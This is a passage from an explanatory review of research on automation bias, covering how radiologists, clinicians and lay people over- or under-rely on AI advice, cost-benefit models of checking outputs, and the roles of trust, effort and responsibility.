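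An invented example shows how this goes wrong. Suppose that 10% of patients have a disease, a radiologist thinks a particular patient has a 50% chance of it, and the AI gives 30%. Because both estimates come from the same X-ray, the AI's lower figure is more likely a reason for the radiologist to come down. If the AI had used separate evidence, its 30% would be a sign of disease, because it is well above 10%, and the radiologist should go up to 79%. A radiologist who treats the evidence as separate, but gives the AI a weight of 0.26, goes up to about 59%, which is a small move in the wrong direction. In the experiment, radiologists' probabilities did rise on average when the AI's figure was between 20% and 60%, whereas the rational benchmark fell.

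*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically when advice becomes harmful because people neglect the overlap between the AI's information and their own. If the overlap is small, people gain from the advice despite this mistake. If it is moderate, a weak AI makes their decisions worse and only a strong one helps. If it is high, either the person or the AI should decide alone. The theory assumes that people never learn to allow for the overlap, which is pessimistic if training can teach them to.

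Later evidence raises some doubt about whether people add up evidence in this way. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, had 377 lay people judge from photographs whether someone was over 21. They gave a probability before and after an AI's verdict of "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21". They changed their probabilities most when the verdict contradicted a firm view, and hardly at all when it confirmed one. Telling half of them how accurate the AI was didn't change the pattern.

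This looks more like averaging than adding evidence. People who average move a fixed share of the way towards the advice, so they move furthest when they start far from it, whereas adding evidence should move undecided people most. Two models that work roughly like averaging predicted the answers better than the type of formula used for the radiologists. People who count evidence twice would also become much surer when the AI agreed with them, and these participants didn't. But they were lay people reacting to a verdict in words, while the radiologists were experts reacting to a probability, so the radiologists may still have done what the 2023 paper describes.

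### Mammograms and wrong suggestions

Radiologists appear far easier to sway in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues. This is the experiment with planted errors in which even very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The suggestions were categories on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging. Moderately experienced radiologists did little better than inexperienced ones, with an accuracy of 81.3% when the suggestion was right and 24.8% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were more likely than the other two groups to follow suggestions that were too high.

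A 2026 experiment led by Filippo Pesapane, a radiologist in Milan, found a smaller effect. His team shifted 30% of an AI's suggestions by one category without telling the six participating radiologists. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, they followed the altered suggestion in 36% of cases when they saw it first and 34% when they saw it after making their own assessment. Asking for a judgement first therefore made little difference here. The most experienced readers followed fewer altered suggestions than the least experienced, but each group had only two people.

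*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, published in October 2026 by Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, tested the effect of a displayed percentage more directly. Twenty radiology residents read invented breast-imaging reports, each with an "AI estimated malignancy risk" and a sentence interpreting it. Some of the percentages were wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points. Early-stage residents chose the right next step in 77% of cases with a sound estimate and 45% of cases with a misleading one. Advanced residents did so in 91% and 89% of cases, respectively.

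Experience does not always prevent over-reliance on AI. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten British breast-screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience interpreted 60 mammograms without AI, and again six weeks later with it. The median share they caught of the cancers that the AI failed to mark fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

Yet they did better with the AI on healthy cases it had wrongly marked, correctly clearing 39% of them, up from 21% without it. The scores beside the marks may help explain this. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the AI's marks carried suspicion scores of only 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on it without the AI, and two did so with it. The low scores may have reassured them despite the warning,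 which would be a kind of anchoring.

### Why some experts move too far and others barely move

The findings differ partly because the researchers count different cases. Dratsch's most striking figures cover only cases where the AI's suggestion was wrong, while Agarwal's weight of 0.26 covers all cases. The first measure could make a radiologist who always moved halfway towards a fairly accurate AI look over-reliant, and the second could make the same radiologist look under-reliant.

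Distrust doesn't explain the difference very well. Dratsch's experiment opened with correct suggestions to build trust, but Agarwal's team also gave their radiologists reason to trust the AI by describing its performance and showing them fifty examples. In a survey at the end, only 16% of the radiologists thought the AI inaccurate. Most apparently thought well of it but still gave it too little weight.

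People's ability to judge without the number seems to matter more. Less experienced readers moved further in the pathology experiment and followed more wrong advice in the mammogram experiments that compared levels of experience. Among the 20 residents, the advanced ones also seemed to recognise the bad estimates. Their median confidence in the AI's figure, on a five-point scale, was 5 when it was sound and 1 when it was misleading, compared with 4 and 3 for early-stage residents. The misleading figures contradicted a written description of the findings, so a resident who knew what the description implied could spot the conflict. A 15-point error in a tumour-cell percentage is much harder to see.

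However, knowledge that protects people from bad numbers can also make them dismiss good ones. The radiologists in Agarwal's study all had relevant training, but they gave the AI's predictions too little weight, even though most of them were less accurate than the AI. AI assistance made them more accurate when they had been unsure, but less accurate when they had been confident that nothing was wrong.

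The form of the output may also matter. A reader has to accept or reject a suggested category whole, but can easily shift their own estimate slightly toward a displayed probability. This explanation is a guess, because no experiment varied the form alone, and the experiments also differed in the task, the participants and how often the AI was wrong.

People's responses also change as they get used to a system. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system that introduced an AI for detecting blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first and 12% by the second year, though some still rejected about half and others accepted nearly all. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking as carefully, and agreement rates alone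 can't show which.

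## Effort and attention: why people do not check

Checking an output takes time and attention, and most checks of a good system find nothing wrong. A radiologist who has confirmed the last fifty clots that the software flagged may look less carefully at the next one. This may be reasonable, depending on how likely the output is to be wrong, how likely a check is to correct it, and how much harm the error would do.

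It pays to check when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the output is wrong, *d* is the chance that a check finds and fixes the error, *L* is the loss if the error gets through, and *c* is the cost of checking. The left side is the average loss that a check prevents.

Suppose a check takes 3 minutes and catches half of all errors, and an error that gets through takes 100 minutes to fix. If the system is wrong 10% of the time, a check saves 0.10 × 0.5 × 100 = 5 minutes on average, more than the 3 minutes it takes. If the system is wrong 5% of the time, a check saves only 2.5 minutes on average and isn't worth making. The break-even error rate is 3 / (0.5 × 100), or 6%.

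Few people do this calculation, but many weigh the same factors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in many steps) said that how closely they checked depended on the stakes, the time they had, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. One user, however, had stopped checking without deciding to, and noticed only when the AI cited an article that didn't exist.

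### Why rare errors get through

The rule implies that people should check a more reliable system less. This table uses the same costs as before, for 1,000 outputs:

| System's error rate | Worth checking? | Errors made | Errors that get through | Total cost in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Yes | 100 | 50 | 8,000 |
| 7% | Yes | 70 | 35 | 6,500 |
| 5% | No | 50 | 50 | 5,000 |
| 1% | No | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |

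When the error rate falls from 7% to 5%, checking is no longer worthwhile, so every error gets through and the number of missed errors rises from 35 to 50. The more accurate system still saves time overall, because it avoids 3,000 minutes of checking while the extra errors waste only 1,500. This holds only if the estimate of 100 minutes lost per error is right.

Real checking is rarely all or nothing, since people can look for longer or shorter. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models this by assuming that the chance of still having missed an error after *V* minutes of checking is *e*^(−*V*/*k*), where *k* is the average time it takes to find one. If *L* is now the extra cost of missing an error rather than catching it, the part of the expected cost that depends on *V* is

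*V* + *pLe*^(−*V*/*k*)

Differentiating with respect to *V* and setting the result to zero gives

*pe*^(−*V*/*k*) = *k* / *L*

The left side is the share of outputs whose errors get through, and the right side doesn't contain *p*. So for someone who checks for the best length of time, that share is the same whatever the system's error rate, until the system is so reliable that checking isn't worthwhile at all. In Lijo's example, *k* is 5 minutes and a missed error costs 590 minutes more than one caught in time:

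| System's error rate | Best checking time | Outputs with an error that gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0.5% |

In this model, improving the system from 10% errors to 1% saves time but doesn't make the finished work any more accurate. (The exact result depends on the assumed formula for finding errors.)

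The model also estimates how much time users lose by misjudging the error rate. A user who believes the rate is 1% when it is actually 10% saves about 12 minutes of work per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall, once the extra errors are included. A user who overestimates the rate tenfold loses only 7 minutes. A user who is unsure of the rate is therefore better off checking too much than too little.

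Lijo calculates that a user would have to check 352 outputs without finding an error to be 95% confident that a system's error rate was below 0.85%, the level at which checking stops being worthwhile. Someone who stops checking after twenty correct outputs may be right about the system, but doesn't have enough evidence yet.

When errors are rare, people who do check also miss a larger share of them. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* describes this "low-prevalence effect" in baggage screening and in mammography, where only 3–5 in 1,000 screening cases have cancer. In the example, if rarity lowered *d* from 0.5 to 0.3, the break-even error rate would rise from 6% to 10%. Some airports insert fake threats into the X-ray images so that screeners see threats more often.

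In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, people looked for target letters in images on which a mock model had drawn boxes. When the model was more accurate, people were faster and more accurate overall, but also more likely to accept a box drawn around the wrong letter. (Frequent false alarms can have the opposite effect, because people learn to ignore them.) However, *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises research in which people depended more on automation as it became more reliable, but by less than the improvement justified. Both findings can hold, because someone can reject too many good outputs and still miss most of the rare bad ones.

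An employer might encourage checking by paying for accuracy, but this gets more expensive as the system improves. If the only reward is a bonus for a correct final answer, the bonus must exceed *c* / (*p* × *d*) to make a check worth the effort. With *c* = 3 and *d* = 0.5, the bonus must exceed 60 when the system is wrong 10% of the time, 600 at 1% and 6,000 at 0.1%. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves in general that the necessary payment grows without limit as the AI approaches perfect accuracy.

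### Watching a system while busy with something else

How demanding a check is depends partly on what else the person is doing. Someone with nothing else to do can glance at a gauge with almost no effort, but a pilot who is steering has to look away from the flight path to do so.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the first experimental evidence that people get worse at monitoring for malfunctions under automation. Forty people operated a flight simulation on a PC for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine was supposed to detect system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The share of malfunctions that the routine detected stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

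After about 20 minutes, people were substantially worse at catching the automation's failures if its reliability was constant than if it changed. But when monitoring was their only task, they caught failures very efficiently in both cases. These results suggest that people can monitor an automated system well, but tend to stop when it behaves steadily and something else needs their attention.

The checking rule explains the effect of the other tasks, which raise *c*. It doesn't as easily explain why people missed more failures when reliability was steady than when it changed, since *p* could be the same on average. One possible reason is that when reliability changes, a check also shows how well the system is working now, which makes checking more valuable than it is with a steady system. Attention may also drift when nothing changes. The experiment counted missed failures, so it can't show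 whether people chose to look less often or their attention lapsed.

The same reasons may explain why Skitka's students, who also had to steer, missed so many of the events that their aid did not flag.

### Making a check cheaper

If people skip checks because checking takes effort, making it easier should reduce over-reliance. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested this idea in five experiments with 731 online participants (*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, 2022). Earlier studies had mostly found that explaining an AI's answers didn't reduce over-reliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that checking the explanations in those studies took about as much effort as doing the task, so people had little reason to use them.

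Participants had to pick the true exit of a maze from four options. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion. Others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze, and if the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

People followed more wrong suggestions on medium mazes (25 × 25 squares) than on easy ones (10 × 10). The highlighted path made no clear difference at either size, but it reduced over-reliance on the hardest mazes (50 × 50). Solving a maze that large unaided takes a long time, while following a coloured line to see whether it crosses a wall is much quicker.

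The next experiment replaced the highlighted path with written directions such as "left, up, right". These contained the same information, but readers had to trace the steps themselves. Over-reliance was higher than with the highlighted path and no lower than with no explanation. Another version made checking easier by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall. Nobody followed a wrong suggestion in this version, though only 15 people saw it.

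On hard mazes, people also followed fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned a 50-cent bonus rather than a one-cent bonus. The last experiment measured how much money people would trade for different kinds of help. People valued explanations more when the mazes were harder and when the explanations were easier to follow.

These results fit the checking rule well. The highlighted path lowered *c* and probably raised *d*, and the bonus raised *L*. But mazes suit explanations unusually well, because a path through a wall proves that the answer is wrong. An explanation of a medical diagnosis or a legal argument can be wrong without containing such a visible error. It may also take as long to assess as the original question, which could be why explanations didn't detectably help people with the law-school test questions in Bansal's experiment.

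Showing more of a system's work doesn't necessarily make it easier to check. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues found that people reviewing a long record of an AI agent's actions missed small errors with large consequences. Alternative displays that focused on the agent's steps gave useful context, but some people used it to justify accepting a wrong result.

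Correcting an error takes effort, as does finding it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI. They corrected fewer wrong labels when correcting them took extra work. A form that lets people accept the AI's answer with one click but asks them to type a reason for changing it would probably have the same effect.

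### Shaw and Nave's puzzles

With a chatbot, people can hand over the whole question instead of part of it. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied this in three experiments with a total of 1,372 people, including a small online repeat of the first. Participants answered seven reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

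A chatbot, ChatGPT running the GPT-4o model, appeared next to the puzzles, and participants could use or ignore it. The experimenters had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, always with a short, confident explanation.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked without the chatbot and 238 had access to it. In the other two, everyone had access on all but one randomly chosen puzzle, which served as the comparison. Some participants in the second experiment had 30 seconds per puzzle. Some in the third could earn 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and were told after every puzzle whether they had got it right.

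| Share of puzzles answered correctly | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Experiment 2, no time limit | 46.9% | 80.0% | 20.4% |
| Experiment 2, 30 seconds | 32.6% | 71.3% | 12.1% |
| Experiment 3, no reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Experiment 3, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The chatbot figures for experiment 2 cover only the 315 of 485 participants who opened the chatbot at least twice, so the gap between those figures is larger. The other rows include puzzles on which people could have opened the chatbot but didn't.

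In the first experiment, people with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers (77%) than people without it (65%), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

#### How often people followed wrong answers

Press reports differ on how often participants followed the chatbot when it was wrong. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Shaw said "over 80%", while other reports give 73%. The paper gives 79.8% for the first experiment and 73.2% for all three together. Both figures cover only puzzles on which a participant opened the chatbot and it was wrong. Participants opened it on only about half of the puzzles, so in the first experiment they followed it on about 42% of all the puzzles for which it had a wrong answer ready.

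Many of these people would have been wrong anyway, because the chatbot gave the same tempting answer that people often reach by themselves. In the first experiment, the wrong chatbot lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points across all puzzles. If it had no effect on the puzzles where people didn't open it, it lowered accuracy by about 27 points on those where they did. So for every 100 times people opened the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it about 80 times, but it caused a net increase of only about 27 wrong answers.

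#### Time pressure, rewards and feedback

The countdown made people less accurate with or without the chatbot. It hardly changed how often they followed a wrong answer (72% with the countdown, 75% without), but it made them less able to replace a wrong answer with the right one. Under the countdown, people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer often got the puzzle wrong anyway. Correct answers from the chatbot also helped more under the countdown, more than doubling accuracy compared with working alone in 30 seconds.

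Monetary rewards and feedback worked better. People rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they saw, up from 20.0%, and accepted slightly more of the right ones, 92.2% compared with 87.6%. So they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, rather than just more suspicious. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, because the same people received both.

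Even so, they followed more than half of the wrong answers. Wrong answers from the chatbot lowered their accuracy by about 19 points compared with working alone, and the other group's by about 12. The drop was larger for the people who were trying harder because they got more questions right on their own.

#### Who resisted

Shaw and Nave examined how three traits related to whether people followed a wrong AI answer or rejected it and found the right one. The odds of following it were about four times as high for each standard deviation of additional trust in AI. The odds were roughly half as high among people who enjoyed effortful thinking more, and nearly two-thirds lower among people who scored higher on a short reasoning test.

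The reasoning result is not surprising, since people who can solve the puzzle will notice when the chatbot's answer differs from their own. The trust result is harder to interpret because, as with Skitka's students, the ratings came after the task, so heavy use of the chatbot may have raised them.

### Is it a mistake to defer?

Shaw and Nave distinguish *cognitive offloading*, in which people hand over part of a task but stay in charge of the reasoning, from *cognitive surrender*, in which they adopt the AI's answer as their own with little scrutiny. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave illustrates offloading with a calculator, which does the arithmetic while a person does the rest of the thinking.

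The distinction is useful, but the experiments don't measure it directly. Shaw and Nave counted a case as surrender if the participant followed the chatbot's wrong answer, and as offloading if the participant rejected it and answered correctly. Someone who worked through the chatbot's explanation but failed to find the flaw would therefore count as surrendering, while someone who glanced at the chatbot and then solved the puzzle without it would count as offloading. When the chatbot was right, a participant's answer doesn't show how carefully they checked.

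There is also a good case that deferring was sensible. Shaw and Nave write that surrender is "not inherently irrational", because a system may simply be better than its user. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. People with it solved about 51% overall, even though the experimenters had rigged it to be wrong about half the time. Participants had no reason to suspect the rigging, and the first two experiments did not reward correct answers.

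Feedback in the third experiment could have shown people that the chatbot was often wrong, so following it there is harder to defend. But a check was still worth only about 6 cents plus a better chance in the lottery, with *p* at 0.5, *d* at about 0.64 (the share that people in this group solved alone) and *L* at 20 cents. Someone who didn't want to do a puzzle for 6 cents wasn't necessarily reasoning badly. The improvement under rewards and feedback suggests that people could have caught more errors but hadn't made the effort.

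People lose little by deferring to a system when they can't do much better themselves. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on questions where a model had low confidence, using the model's natural mistakes. People adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong, but those who rejected a wrong suggestion still found the right answer only 29% of the time. It is less clear how people behave with a chatbot that is nearly always right. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that wrong advice made people less ready to admit ignorance, but it used questions that the AI almost always got wrong.

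Deferring is harder to defend when the person needs more than an answer. A student who copies a correct solution gets the marks but may not learn the method. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) argues that generative AI reduced what students retained from mathematics problems because they could hand over the reasoning itself, which they can't do with a calculator. In the checking rule, *L* would have to include that lost learning, and a student with a deadline may well leave it out.

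*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who has no biases and chooses how much to delegate and check. The worker can still check less than the employer would want, because the worker loses less from a failure than the employer does. In the model, small differences in how well people detect errors can also produce sudden changes in behaviour, so that one worker checks carefully while a slightly less able one delegates everything.

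The earlier numbers illustrate how this might happen on a hospital ward. Suppose an error does 100 units of harm to the hospital and its patients, but only 50 to the nurse who missed it. The hospital would want a check whenever the software is wrong more than 6% of the time, but a check is worthwhile for the nurse only above 12%. If the software is wrong 8% of the time, a nurse may skip checks that the patients need without misjudging the software.

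## Trust, authority and responsibility

Few users can work out whether an output is worth checking, because they can't see how the system works or test it on enough cases, so in practice they go by how much they trust the system. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Some philosophers object that people can rely on a machine but not trust it, because trust presupposes goodwill in whoever is trusted. Everett, Claessens and colleagues, in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (2026), reply that people treat AI systems as things they can trust, whether or not that makes sense.

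Lee and See distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. People's beliefs about a system shape their trust, which shapes what they intend to do, but circumstances affect whether they do it. A nurse may trust sepsis software but ignore it because opening the screen takes too long, or doubt it but follow it because the ward is busy. Trust matters most when a system is too complex to understand fully and no written procedure covers the situation.

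### When trust fits the system

Lee and See call the match between trust and a system's actual ability *calibration*. Trust that exceeds the system's ability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty overtrusted a faulty navigation system and sailed off course for 24 hours before running aground. Paper-mill operators showed distrust when they rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

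Someone can have the right amount of trust on average and still rely on a system at the wrong times. A nurse's trust has poor *resolution* if it is almost the same for software that is right 95% of the time as for software that is right 70% of the time. Trust lacks *specificity* if it doesn't vary between a system's functions or as conditions change. The nurse might trust a program's drug-dosing advice because its sepsis alerts are good, or trust the alerts as much as usual when the lab results they depend on are late.

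People base their trust on what a system has done, how it works and what its designers built it for. A few failures can destroy trust that rests only on a good record. Someone who also knows the system's purpose and how it works is more likely to predict where it will fail.

### How closely reliance follows trust

People who trust a system more follow it only slightly more. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the correlations between trust and reliance across people and found that they were low on average. The link is stronger when researchers ask about trust in the advice itself. In *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* (2026), 146 people had disagreed with an AI about how urgent a medical problem was. Their trust in its advice had a correlation of 0.35 with following it, compared with 0.07 for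 their general tendency to trust.

Romeo and Conti's review gives a higher figure, with trust explaining up to 24.1% of the variation in reliance. The figure comes from *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), an experiment by Küper and colleagues with 223 dermatologists. But the test statistics printed beside it imply about 6%, so 24.1% is probably the correlation (0.24) rather than its square. Dermatologists who trusted the system more followed more of its advice, whether right or wrong, and their trust didn't help them tell good advice from bad.

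Even people who sense that an output is weak may follow it. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 59 nurses and nine physicians each judged AI recommendations for 21 invented patients. They rated wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than right ones on a seven-point trust scale, yet accepted half of the wrong ones. They also rejected 16% of the right ones. The AI was wrong on 11 of the 21 cases and the clinicians received feedback after each, so they had plenty of reason to be suspicious.

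Convenience can also lead people to rely on a source they trust less. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) doubted AI's competence and trusted human experts more, but they relied heavily on AI and consulted experts less, partly because of social barriers to asking.

### Overtrust or a shortcut?

In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey attributed automation bias to overtrust, arguing that people defer to the machine because they think it is better than it is. Mosier and Skitka saw the bias as a mental shortcut that saves people the work of gathering and weighing information. On their account, people can rely on the output without any special belief in the machine's authority.

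If people over-rely on a system because they trust it too much, they should overrate it, and correcting their opinion should reduce the over-reliance. If they rely on it as a shortcut, they may over-rely even when they rate it correctly or underrate it, as Skitka's students did, and they should do so most when checking is laborious.

Jovchevski and colleagues describe an experiment by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues in which most people expected an automated aid to do much better than a human one. Explaining why the aid might make mistakes raised their trust in it, even though they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had. *Interacting with fallible AI* (2025), however, reports four small experiments in which encouraging people to distrust an AI's wrong image labels did not improve their performance.

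In Skitka's own results, belief in the superiority of computers strongly predicted commission errors when the contradicting information was in plain view, but only weakly when people had to go and find it. The accounts may therefore fit together, with effort largely determining whether people look at the other evidence and trust mattering more once they have seen it.

Jovchevski and colleagues make a similar distinction in their definition. In *weak automation bias*, people follow an output without consulting accessible evidence against it. For instance, medical students who received wrong prescribing advice looked up less of the information that would have exposed the error. In *strong automation bias*, people attend to the contrary evidence but follow the output anyway. Jovchevski and colleagues regard the weak form as negligence and the strong form as deference, which they think interferes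 with people's autonomy and with their duty to use their own judgement when the stakes are high.

The strong form is hard to demonstrate. Jovchevski and colleagues cite the 38 reversals in the pathology experiment, but some of these may have been ordinary inconsistency. A trust game by Artur Klingbeil and colleagues provides better evidence. Players read a stranger's record of past choices, judged whether the stranger would cooperate, and then decided whether to cooperate themselves. Among players who thought the stranger very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% cooperated when they received advice to do so that was labelled as coming from an AI. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect.

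A critic could say that deferring was rational for such people because they lacked confidence in their own judgement. Jovchevski and colleagues answer that calibration depends on the system's ability, not the user's confidence. They imagine a loan officer who hesitantly judges an applicant creditworthy. The AI labels the applicant high-risk, but the officer knows that its training data included too few people with irregular incomes like the applicant's. If the officer defers because the AI is usually right, and the decision turns out to be wrong, Jovchevski and colleagues would call the deference biased.

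The example works because the officer has a specific reason to doubt the AI in this case. Without one, a person who is right less often than the system should usually defer to it. The paper accepts that deference can be rational when a system is much better than people at something they can't verify. But the paper also judges overtrust partly by whether decisions turned out wrong, which risks counting bad luck as bias.

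### Expertise, AI literacy and cognitive profile

Romeo and Conti conclude that trust and task difficulty are the main drivers of automation bias, but that neither explains why people differ so much in how prone they are to it. They also cite professional expertise, knowledge of AI and cognitive profile (how a person tends to think) as factors.

Expertise in the subject protects people from over-reliance most consistently, though far from completely. In one experiment, 30 doctors read heart traces with automated diagnoses. When the diagnosis was wrong, accuracy fell from 85% to 42% among cardiology fellows and from 86% to 27% among the other doctors. Disliking AI does not offer the same protection. In another experiment, radiologists rated AI advice lower than other physicians did, but still relied on it.

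Knowledge of AI has a less straightforward effect. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn had 9,000 people identify aircraft and recorded how often they switched their answers after an AI's recommendation. People who knew almost nothing about AI tended to reject its advice, those who knew a moderate amount followed it too much, and those who knew the most came closest to relying on it appropriately. Romeo and Conti infer that a little knowledge makes people overconfident. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), however, people with greater AI literacy relied more on a conversational AI. This could fit the same pattern if few of the participants were experts, but it is a reason to doubt that a short course in AI would reduce over-reliance.

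People who enjoy effortful thinking benefit more from interfaces that make them think first. A general readiness to trust seems to matter less, and may even help. In Klingbeil's game, naturally more trusting people followed the advice less. Lee and See describe an older experiment in which high scorers on a complacency questionnaire caught 53% of an automated system's failures, compared with 19% for low scorers.

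Three of the 35 studies found no automation bias. Their participants mainly accepted advice that matched what they already thought. In one study, people deciding whether to end teachers' contracts were more willing to act on a low algorithmic score when the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name than a Dutch one. Neither overtrust nor saving effort explains that pattern well, since both should make people follow the score regardless of the name. Romeo and Conti selected studies that examined automation bias or over-reliance, so the ratio of three to 32 doesn't show how common the bias is.

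### Handing over responsibility

People may also defer to an algorithm because doing so shifts the blame. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers doubted that risk-assessment tools predicted behaviour reliably, but preferred to use them because it made their decisions less risky for themselves. They don't count this as automation bias, because the cause is the institution's incentives, but people still accept wrong outputs.

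*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people shift responsibility to an AI, in an online experiment with 200 participants. They judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000, then saw an AI's verdict and could change their answer. The screen also showed 102 of them which features of the car had influenced the verdict. The researchers had altered some of the data so that the AI was right only half the time, and they gave no feedback. Afterwards, participants rated how clear the AI's reasoning was, how competent the AI was, and how responsible it was for the outcome.

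On average, participants made 1.0 negative consultations, giving up a right answer for a wrong one, and 0.6 positive ones. The researchers then estimated how perceived clarity, which they call transparency, was related to the negative ones:

| Route from perceived transparency to negative consultations | Strength |
|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 |
| Through greater trust | 0.796 × 0.265 = +0.211 |
| Through responsibility shifted to the AI | 0.664 × 0.327 = +0.217 |
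| Total | +0.173 |

Statisticians call this pattern *competitive mediation*, in which a cause's indirect effects, acting through intermediate steps called mediators, oppose its direct effect. Seeing the AI's reasoning may directly help someone notice that it didn't account for a car's high mileage. It may also make the AI seem expert and in charge, so the person examines its output less. In these estimates, the harmful indirect effects outweigh the helpful direct one.

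The "direct" figure compares people who reported the same trust and assigned the AI the same responsibility. Among them, those who found the AI clearer made fewer wrong reversals. Without that adjustment, the correlation between transparency and wrong reversals is slightly positive (0.139). Transparency and trust were so closely correlated (0.774) that few people rated one high and the other low, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate.

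The study design supports much weaker causal conclusions than the table suggests. Matschak and colleagues randomised only the explanations, and the correlation between seeing them and making wrong reversals was 0.105, too small to distinguish from zero with 200 people. They measured everything else in the chain with a questionnaire at the end, by which time relying on the AI could already have raised the ratings. They also asked whether the outcome was the AI's "responsibility (contribution)", and a participant who had copied the AI's answers could truthfully agree. To show that a shift of responsibility causes over-reliance, researchers would have to manipulate responsibility directly.

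Experiments that test whether accountability reduces over-reliance have had mixed results. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, found that people showed less automation bias when the experimenters held them accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But making pilots accountable had no significant effect in Mosier's study. In a personnel-selection experiment that Romeo and Conti review, telling people that an AI could be wrong made them check its recommendations more thoroughly, but stressing their responsibility did not. One reason the results differ could be that telling people they are responsible may not always make them feel responsible.

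### When the AI predicts the user

An AI's supposed authority can influence people even when they never see its output. Naito and Shirado (2026) tested this with a version of Newcomb's paradox in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*.

A player faces two boxes and may take both or only Box B. Box A holds $1. An AI has already predicted the player's choice. Box B holds $3 if the AI predicted "only B" and is empty if it predicted "both". The player doesn't know the prediction and can't change what is in the box.

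| | AI predicted "only B" | AI predicted "both" |
|---|---|---|
| Player takes only B | $3 | $0 |
| Player takes both | $4 | $1 |

Taking both boxes pays a dollar more than taking only B, whatever the AI predicted. The case for taking only B is that a good predictor will have foreseen that choice and filled the box. If the AI is right with probability *q* whichever choice the player makes, players who take only B get 3*q* dollars on average, and players who take both get 1 + 3(1 − *q*) dollars. Taking only B therefore pays more on average when *q* is above two-thirds. Philosophers still disagree about which reasoning is correct, and Naito and Shirado don't call either choice irrational.

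The paper reports four studies with 1,305 people in total. In the first two, 41–45% of players in the AI groups took only box B, giving up a guaranteed dollar. The paper's statement that over 40% treated the AI as an authority on their own behaviour is based on these figures. But when a random device filled the box instead, 26% of players in the first study and 15% in the second still took only box B. In the two studies combined, about 43% made that choice with the AI and 18% without it, so the supposed prediction changed the choice of roughly one player in four. There was no real prediction, and players had no information about the AI's accuracy.

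Saving effort can't easily explain this result, because there was nothing to check and taking both boxes was no harder than taking only B. Belief in the AI's authority probably played some part, but simple overtrust doesn't explain the result either. In the second study, players guessed on average that the AI would be right about 62% of the time, and those who took only B gave similar estimates to those who took both. Attitudes towards AI didn't predict the choice, but players with higher AI literacy were more likely to take only B.

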